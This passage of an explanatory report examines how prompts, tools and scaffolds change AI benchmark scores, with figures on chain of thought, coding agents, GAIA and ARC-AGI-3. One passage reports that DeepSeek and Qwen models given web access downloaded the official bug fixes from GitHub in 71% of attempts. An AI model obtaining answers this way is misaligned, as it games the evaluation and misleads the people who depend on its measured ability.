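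Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) had already used the same idea in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* to deal with awkward metrics. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points but not much more to score 15 or 20, so the average score climbs unevenly during training. They replaced each average score with the least compute that any model in the family needs to reach it, and the learning curves then followed a regular pattern. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of two such amounts of compute.

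### Floors, ceilings and conflicting rankings

The derivation fails when the score stops changing with $q$. On a small test, for example, a weak model and one half as good may both score zero. If ordinary models of every size trained so far score zero, there is no curve from which to estimate $C'$. This problem is common with agent scaffolds. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, however large it is, so Davidson and colleagues declined to estimate a gain for many scaffolds.

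The formula also gives misleading results when the baseline does not improve with scale. In the second set of estimates for chain of thought, the eighth test consisted of algebra problems on which the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one. Reasoning step by step raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute.

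Near a ceiling, small differences in the score correspond to large differences in compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which uses the compute-equivalent gain to measure the harm from training on repeated text, assumes that loss falls with compute towards a minimum $E$ that no model can beat:

$$L(C) = E + K C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $K$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. If an enhancement lowers the loss from $L$ to $L^*$, the gain is

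$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - E}{L^* - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

For example, if $\gamma = 0.15$ and the enhancement lowers the loss by 0.02, the gain is 1.14 for a model that starts 1.0 above the minimum loss and 4.4 for one that starts 0.1 above it. A small error in the measured loss or in the estimate of $E$ can therefore change the result a great deal when the model is close to the minimum. Fang and colleagues allowed for both limits on MMLU by fitting a curve that starts at 25%, the score from guessing, and levels off at about 94%, an estimate of the highest achievable score.

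The assumption of a single underlying quantity can also be wrong. Fang and colleagues compared two ways of improving a 6.4-billion-parameter model, and found that letting it look things up corrected some answers that doubling its size did not, and vice versa. Two systems with the same score may therefore be good at different things, and another metric could rank them differently. OpenAI's InstructGPT is an extreme case. Its training in following instructions produced a gain above 3,900 when judged by how often people preferred its replies, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues consider the higher figure too optimistic because the training directly optimised for people's preferences.

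A published compute ratio can change when two evaluation measures rank models differently. Diffusion language models generate text by filling in hidden words over several passes, and an earlier study found that they need about 16 times as much pretraining compute as ordinary models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reproduced roughly that gap, then changed only the evaluation, which removed about a third of it. The ratio could not have changed if the old and new measures had ranked all the models in the same order.

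### From a gain to years of progress

To convert a compute-equivalent gain $G$ into time, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly growth in training compute, $r$:

$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log r}$$

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a gain of 10 is worth about 1.7 years of growth. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, gives a somewhat higher rate for leading language models of fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, a gain of 5 is worth one year, a gain of 10 (roughly Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models) 1.4 years, and a gain of 20 1.9 years.

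These figures describe an average, and growth varies from one model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, each whole-numbered generation of GPT had historically taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern.

Ordinary progress also comes from better algorithms and data, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about 10 times a year for this reduction, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that would make ordinary progress equivalent to 50 times more compute each year. A gain equivalent to 10 times more compute would then match about seven months of ordinary progress, or a year if the reduction were only twofold. However, the newsletter's estimate includes improvements made after pretraining,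 so this comparison partly measures elicitation advances against a trend that already includes them.

These jumps are small by historical standards. AI Impacts counted a discontinuity as moderate only if it equaled at least ten years of progress. At fivefold yearly growth, an elicitation advance would need a nearly 10-million-fold gain to qualify. But AI Impacts designed that threshold for things like ships and bridges, whose records often stood for years. In AI, 1.4 years of progress can separate one generation of models from the next.

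### Adding gains together, and very large gains

A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another, or even to another part of the same benchmark. In the lookup experiment, the average gain across the five models was 2.5 on humanities questions and 6.2 on science and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as training with five times the compute, which tends to improve a model on many tasks.

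Forecasters also can't safely multiply separate gains together. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements to network design and training had a combined gain of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Fang and colleagues found no such shortfall with two methods applied at inference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, looking up passages gave a gain of 3.6 and taking a majority vote over several answers gave 2.1. Using both gave a gain of 8.1, slightly above the product of about 7.5. How well gains combine probably depends on whether the methods fix the same mistakes, but there is too little evidence for a general rule.

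Estimates of very large gains are the least reliable, because researchers usually get them by extrapolating far beyond the data. For LATS on a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues used two ordinary models whose scores differed by 15 points for about a tenfold difference in compute. LATS had improved on an earlier agent by 39 points, which is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If the tenfold difference had been worth 20 points instead, the factor would have been about 90.

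Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, had the most extreme figure in the survey. On competition mathematics problems, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1.2 million for the fine-tuning combined with majority voting. Even for the smallest PaLM model, which took roughly $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, that implies a training run of over $4 \times 10^{28}$ operations. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$. Nobody could carry out a run that large to check the estimate, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these numbers implausibly high. Such a figure is best read as evidence that more pretraining alone could not feasibly have achieved the same score.

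## Prompts, tools and scaffolds around an unchanged model

Prompts, tools and scaffolds can raise a model's score without changing its weights. In 2022 a new style of prompt tripled one model's score on school mathematics. Researchers have since compared scaffolds around the same model, and their results look contradictory. One 2026 study found that a single model's score differed by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, while other studies that year found differences too small to tell from chance.

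### Room for intermediate steps

Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, eight solved examples before each problem from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples showed only the answers and 57% when they also showed the working.

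A likely reason is that a network passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with $l$ steps, each depending on the one before, may need a number of layers that grows at least in proportion to $l$. A model that has to answer at once must fit the whole calculation into its layers. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input when it produces the next token. Suppose a farmer packs 23 boxes of 12 eggs, breaks 40 eggs and divides the rest equally among four shops. A model can write 276, then 236, then 59, so it doesn't have to do the full calculation within a single token.

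Smaller models did not benefit from writing out their reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues found that the benefit on mathematics problems began at about 10²³ training operations, which corresponds to a 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the threshold was a 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Written steps probably help only if the model is highly reliable at each step, because a single mistake can spoil the final answer. A weaker model may do better by guessing the answer directly.

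The effect of elicitation therefore depends on scale. A researcher who tried the new prompt on a model with 8 billion parameters would have seen no gain, and could easily have concluded that the method was useless. The threshold also depends on the task and the training. Small models trained to write out intermediate results got better at adding eight-digit numbers from only 40 million parameters upwards. Wei and colleagues stress that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it.

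### Facts, exact computation and second chances

A tool can supply a fact that the model never learned, which no prompt could draw out. If the model can run code, it can also get exact answers to calculations that it would often get wrong on its own, provided that it writes the right program.

Tools and scaffolds have made a particularly large difference to tasks on websites. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compiles published scores on WebArena, a benchmark in which models shop, post in forums and manage software projects on copies of real sites. GPT-4o completed 13.1% of the tasks in a basic set-up and 54.6% in the best scaffold, while GPT-4 completed 14.9% and 33.0%. The scores come from separate papers with different search budgets and ways of displaying a page, so they show how much the whole set-up matters but not the effect of each part.

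A tool can also give the model the answer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* initially gave models web access while they repaired known software bugs, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The study discarded those runs and blocked the network.

Scaffolds add memory, checks and further attempts. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and does little more than pass the model's commands to a terminal, up to a limit on cost or steps. Larger scaffolds also save notes for later sessions, start helper agents and test the work before they let the model finish. Before each action, METR's Triframe scaffold calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several more times to propose actions, and then again in separate calls to rate the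 proposals. It carries out only the action with the highest rating.

Many of these features prevent a specific kind of failure. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *ReCreate* that coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted fix empty. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%, although the check gave the model no information about programming. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated system kept improving a scaffold that began with only a terminal. The improvement came from better tools, long-term memory and the code that runs between model calls, not from the new instructions alone.

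### One model in several scaffolds

GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 of its easiest questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model must write a complete plan before it can use any tool.

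On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. These scores exclude runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's API. If the crashed runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The fault mainly affected the two scaffolds with planners. It occurred when a web page fetch returned an error, so the excluded runs may have been harder than average, and the real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

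ReAct also used different tools. It had an interactive web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points combine the effect of the tools with the effect of planning and review. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of their structure. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with planner-then-executor and 75% with planner-actor-rater, though the margins of error overlap.

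Before running the experiment, Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. With crashed runs excluded, the prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones:

| Model, from least to most capable | Gap between best and worst scaffold, easier questions | Same gap, harder questions | Gain from ReAct to planner-actor-rater, harder questions |
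|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points | 28 points |

Opus, the most capable of the three, gained the most on the harder questions. That ranking excludes crashed runs, and Haiku has the largest gap if they count as failures. Capability also can't fully explain the size of the gap, which was only 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same questions. These results suggest only that the gap did not reliably shrink as models improved.

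Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. They looked at which bugs each agent fixed as well as how many. The best agent fixed 147 and the other four fixed between 102 and 119 each. All five agents fixed the same 52 bugs, and 184 were fixed by at least one. An evaluator who used only the best agent would have missed 37 bugs that GPT-4o could fix with another agent.

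Luck probably explains some of those 37. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reran models in the same harness on 45 difficult bugs, and a median of 13% of the outcomes changed. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. Five runs of one scaffold would therefore also have fixed more bugs between them than the best single run. Luck is less likely to explain the best agent's lead of 28 bugs, or about 9 percentage points. In an earlier study the paper cites, ten identical runs on a similar benchmark differed by at most 6 points.

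### Scaffolds written by stronger models

In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write scaffolds for the smaller GPT-5-mini. Opus read records of GPT-5-mini's attempts at about 20 practice tasks in each area, looked for the causes of failure, and edited the instructions, tools and stored notes. GPT-5-mini then averaged 66.2% on new tasks from 13 test sets, compared with 60.1% for the best of three human-designed methods. Those methods were general-purpose prompting techniques, so an expert who built an agent for each area might have done better.

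The improvement depended on the task and on which model wrote the scaffolds. The score rose from 64.5% to 77% on problems with NumPy, a numerical programming library, but by less than 2 points on the two software-repair sets. When GPT-5-mini wrote the scaffolds for itself, they failed to beat the human-designed methods in most areas.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% and the full-size GPT-5.4 scored 62%. Various models, most of them stronger than GPT-5.4-mini, then wrote 57 scaffolds for it after seeing 5% of the questions. Every scaffold raised its score, to 76% on average, and the best, written by GPT-5.5, raised it to 91%.

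Much of this gain came from ordinary code in many of the scaffolds that answered questions by rule, without calling GPT-5.4-mini. One of the four tests could be reduced almost entirely to whether a character had seen something change. In the scaffold that scored 91%, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In another, written by Claude Opus 4.7, they answered every question and scored 88%, so replacing GPT-5.4-mini with any other model would have given the same score. That score is a fair measure of the complete system, but it isn't evidence of latent capability in GPT-5.4-mini's weights.

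A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less from the same treatment. Its average score rose from 76% to 87%, partly because it scored 98% on one of the tests unaided and had almost no room to improve there. Its score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test. Extra rules and instructions can make a model fail questions it would otherwise get right.

Here the weaker model gained more, whereas Opus gained most on GAIA's harder questions. These results are compatible because the scaffolds helped in different ways. Code that answers a question helps a weak model most, but a scaffold that requires the model to write and follow a plan helps only if the model can plan well enough. On GAIA's easier questions, Haiku scored 23% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its scores with the other two scaffolds. Chain-of-thought prompting placed a similar demand on small models in 2022.

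### Comparisons that found little difference

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Most of its estimates use two simple scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Critics suspected that models would do much better in commercial coding products, given the effort put into them. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

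Neither Claude Code nor Codex made a statistically significant difference. METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the preliminary estimate for Claude Code.

The comparison was demanding because each product faced whichever of METR's two scaffolds had seemed better for its model in early measurements, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The products were also at a disadvantage because people usually check in on them during the work, and METR's tests involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for that product, might do better there, but doubts that its time horizon would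 be more than twice as long.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, found a similar result for success rates but a very different one for token use. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses. Yet Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the Goose harness and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio for MiniMax was almost the same.

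With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference in success. The largest gap was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18. Vats and Golev also gave the harnesses largely identical instructions, which removed one way they normally differ. The 40-fold ratio is far too large to be sampling noise, but they acknowledge that the harnesses may count tokens differently. Both harnesses took a similar number of turns, so most of the difference was in the tokens recorded per turn.

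*What Does a Harness Buy?* tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and four of those models on a further 445 bugs. In eight of the twelve pairwise comparisons between harnesses on those bugs, it ruled out a difference of more than 5 points with 90% confidence.

One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, whose fix rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended with a reply cut short, 33 failed. Raising the limit improved the results, but not by a statistically significant amount. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, by 14 points on the 45 difficult bugs but by less than 2 on the larger set.

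These are comparisons between existing scaffolds. If three scaffolds give the same score, they may all have reached the limit of the model's latent capability, or they may all lack the same useful feature.

### Spreads on software benchmarks

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs that human reviewers have checked, suggest that the choice of scaffold matters less for newer models. Guo and colleagues collected the scores from public reports. The last column compares the odds of success (bugs fixed divided by bugs not fixed) in the best and worst scaffolds.

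| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Difference | Odds in best ÷ odds in worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 points | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points | 1.1 |

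Differences in percentage points tend to shrink as scores approach 100%, which could have produced the pattern by itself, but the odds ratio is less affected by this compression and also falls. The trend is still weaker than it looks in the table. The lowest entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and at least some of the others used an updated model from October 2024. Without that entry, the range is only 49.0% to 53.6%. The reports also differ in how much reasoning they allowed, and the two newest models have only two or three entries each.

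The spread has stayed wide on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models complete tasks in a command-line environment. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its public leaderboard with results from at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. With the harness held fixed, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%. Changing the harness could thus move a score about as much as moving from one of those versions to the next.

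Leaderboards exaggerate the differences between harnesses that an ordinary user would see, because teams can tune their harnesses to the benchmark and because the gap between the best and worst results tends to grow as more teams enter. Vats and Golev found smaller gaps on a related benchmark, possibly because they used existing harnesses and gave them similar instructions.

### Why the results differ

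Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The largest gains are over set-ups that lack something the model needs, such as a usable view of a web page. METR and *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared scaffolds that already worked well. Once a scaffold provides the essentials, further engineering may add little. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines long, and 77.6% with the far more elaborate OpenHands.

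How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. A terminal lets a coding model search files, run tests and undo mistakes, so a missing feature is often easy to replace. On the 45 difficult bugs, removing either the editing tools or the terminal from Claude Code changed Claude Opus 5's score by no more than one bug. A model using a website has fewer ways to compensate if the scaffold displays the page badly. Scaffolds may also help more in games with unfamiliar rules, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

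Developers have also trained newer models to do some things that once required a scaffold. Of the 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, 45 told the model to reason step by step. Those 45 scored only 0.7 points higher on average than the other 12, although the two groups also differed in other ways. Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, which may have left more for an external planner to add. Repeating the experiment with reasoning switched on, and with the same tools in all three scaffolds, would show how much of the 28 points remains.

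Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Even so, a model doesn't always perform best in its developer's own product. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. Training a model to use tools in general may matter more than fitting it to a particular product, but none of these studies separates the two effects.

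## One model, two scaffolds: the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its "low" reasoning setting, scored 17.5% on it in one scaffold and 98.0% in another. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, ran both tests on the same games, so the comparison is cleaner than most comparisons compiled from separate papers. But the scoring rule magnifies some differences, and the lower-scoring scaffold lacked a kind of memory that OpenAI's models normally have.

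### The games and the score

Each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but isn't told what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, about ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept a game only if at least two completed it. Many people still fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one public game, but only two of fourteen finished another.

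The score counts moves, not time or tokens. If a typical first-time player who completed a level needed $h$ actions (roughly the median) and the model needed $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. The designers squared the ratio because a linear score would give half credit to a model that used twice as many actions as a person. With the square, that model gets 25%. Official runs also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

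Within a game, each level's weight is its number, so level six counts six times as much as level one. The game score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels the model completed. In an example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model that finishes the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

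Efficiency can matter as much as completion under this rule. In a six-level game, a model that completes the first three levels in as many actions as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%, while a model that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test leading models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. Scores on the public and semi-private sets are not interchangeable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize describes them as harder in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set in ARC Prize's own tests, which fits the paper's account. Anyone can study the public games,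 which makes them a weaker test. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human games.

### Two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best official score on the semi-private games was 0.5%. Sol's 7.8% was a large improvement, but OpenAI was puzzled that it wasn't higher, since the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays to see where earlier models went wrong. OpenAI staff did the same with Sol's attempts and traced many of its mistakes to the scaffold.

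OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The first was that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the reasoning behind them. If it worked out over twenty moves that a certain tile opens a door but didn't put that in its notes, it had to work it out again on the next turn.

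The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold no more than 42 frames, and some games take hundreds of moves. Players learn how a game works in the early levels, so losing the record of them probably does the most harm on the later levels, which carry the most weight in the score.

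OpenAI ran Sol on the public games and kept its reasoning from turn to turn. It also used compaction instead of deletion, so the model's software summarised a long history and continued from the summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The improved set-up used about a sixth as many output tokens because Sol no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. By contrast, gains from longer reasoning or more attempts require more inference compute. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings on the score, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

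### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

In September ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two scaffolds. Its standard one has the same minimal interface for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, which it calls the Provider Adapter, uses the company's own features for managing memory. For Astra these were the same two as in OpenAI's July test, retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games:

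| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider's scaffold | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

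Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's scaffold with reasoning effort set to none. This was 34 points higher than its score in the standard scaffold at maximum effort, and the run cost slightly less. At matched effort, the provider's scaffold cost between 34% and 60% less than the standard one.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard scaffold and almost none in the provider's. This may be because a model that loses its earlier thinking has to reconstruct it on every turn, and more effort helps it do so. But with effort set to none, the model should have little private reasoning to retain, so the gain there probably came mostly from better handling of history. ARC Prize publishes single runs, so the small differences within the provider's column may be noise. The low setting's score of 17.5%, half the score with no reasoning, is harder to attribute to noise, and its cause is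 unclear.

Other companies' models show the same kind of gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a provider's scaffold and 49.8% with the standard one, while OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard scaffold, 81.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists its best score as 97.7%.

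In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, up from Sol's 7.8%. Changing the scaffold raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%. Many reports of Astra's launch compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the two scores come from different scaffolds.

### How much of the jump comes from squaring

Taking the square root of an overall score roughly undoes the squaring. Sol's scores of 13.3% and 38.3% become 36% and 62%, so the higher score is 1.7 times the lower one instead of nearly three times, although the gap is still about 25 points. Astra's best scores in the two scaffolds, 62.7% and 99.9%, become 79% and about 100%, so the gap falls from 37 points to 21.

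This is only an illustration, because the square root of an average differs from the average of the square roots. Sol could have scored 13.3% by finishing every level with 2.7 times as many actions as a person, which would make its unsquared score 36%. It could also have finished 13.3% of the levels, by weight, in as many actions as a person and failed the rest. Its unsquared score would then be 13.3% too, since squaring doesn't change a one or a zero.

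If we ignore the small bonus for beating the human baseline, every other combination falls between these two. Sol's unsquared score was therefore between 13% and 36% before the change and between 38% and 62% after it. The gain without squaring could be anywhere from 2 to 49 points.

The evidence suggests that squaring made only a modest difference. ARC Prize found "a more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. At maximum effort in the provider's scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Sol may well have been less efficient than Astra, so Astra's figure is weaker evidence about the July result.

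Counts of completed games, which involve no squaring, follow a similar pattern. *Memento 3* (2026) lists four scaffolds that scored 20.5%, 38.1%, 78.4% and 85.1% on the 25 public games and completed 3, 6, 20 and 19 of them, respectively. *Schema* (2026) tested four model configurations, first in the basic scaffold and then in one that has the model write each game's rules as a program. Scores rose from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%, and games won rose from 0–6 to 22–25.

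The order of the levels may distort the score more than the square does. A model can't attempt level four until it has finished level three, and the last levels carry the most weight. Suppose that a model plays at human pace and has the same independent chance $p$ of finishing each level it reaches. Its expected score on a six-level game is

$$\frac{p + 2p^2 + 3p^3 + 4p^4 + 5p^5 + 6p^6}{21}$$

This gives 9% when $p$ is 0.5, 40% when it is 0.8 and 80% when it is 0.95. Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% would need $p$ to go from about 0.58 to 0.79, which halves its chance of failing a level. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% would need $p$ to go from about 0.9 to more than 0.99. The assumption of equal, independent chances is crude, since levels differ in difficulty and a model that has grasped the rules on level two is more likely to pass level three. Still, the calculation suggests that a model's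 improvement on individual levels can be substantial but less dramatic than the rise in its headline score.

### An elicitation advance or a handicap removed?

OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. On this view, the standard scaffold put Sol in conditions it had not been trained for, and the July test only removed that handicap. The human testers did not have this handicap, since people can remember what they were thinking from one move to the next.

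François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allowing general-purpose settings that are available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and cost clearly.

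There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the difference in interfaces partly explains the official lead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 over Sol, 30.2% to 7.8%. OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't show which model was better, because it comes from the public games, while the other two scores come from the semi-private ones.

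ARC Prize has kept the standard scaffold and now reports both results. It argues that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that the model receives all the information it needs and can decide what to write down. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that scaffold. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do well with only its own notes. However, the standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes, which is a different skill from working out the rules of a game.

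The July result seems better described as "handicap removed", because the two settings were not new and OpenAI's customers were already using the model with them. But anyone who relied on the official score would still have underestimated a model that was already in wide use.

The handicap argument can't explain the scaffolds that go far beyond a company's ordinary settings. All of these scores are for Sol on the 25 public games:

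| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard scaffold | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NOOA, from Nvidia | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.4% |
| Tycho | 100% |

The last three let the model do things like write and run code, keep long-term records and test its theory of a game against what has happened so far. The NOOA figure comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). The Schema score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They raised it by using a higher reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80, then keeping the better result. All three count as elicitation advances, since their methods were not part of the product. However, their designers could study the public games, so some of the gain may reflect knowledge of this benchmark.

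It is also uncertain which parts of a scaffold matter. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared four versions of an agent on the public games, using two older OpenAI models. Requiring the agent to write its theory of the game as a runnable program changed the score by between −7.7 and +4.1 points. A newer model or more reasoning effort helped every version. With a strong model, fairly ordinary tools may be enough. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software company behind Strands Agents says it achieved that score on the public games with Opus 5, a command line, file tools and a searchable log of past moves.

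### Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar games

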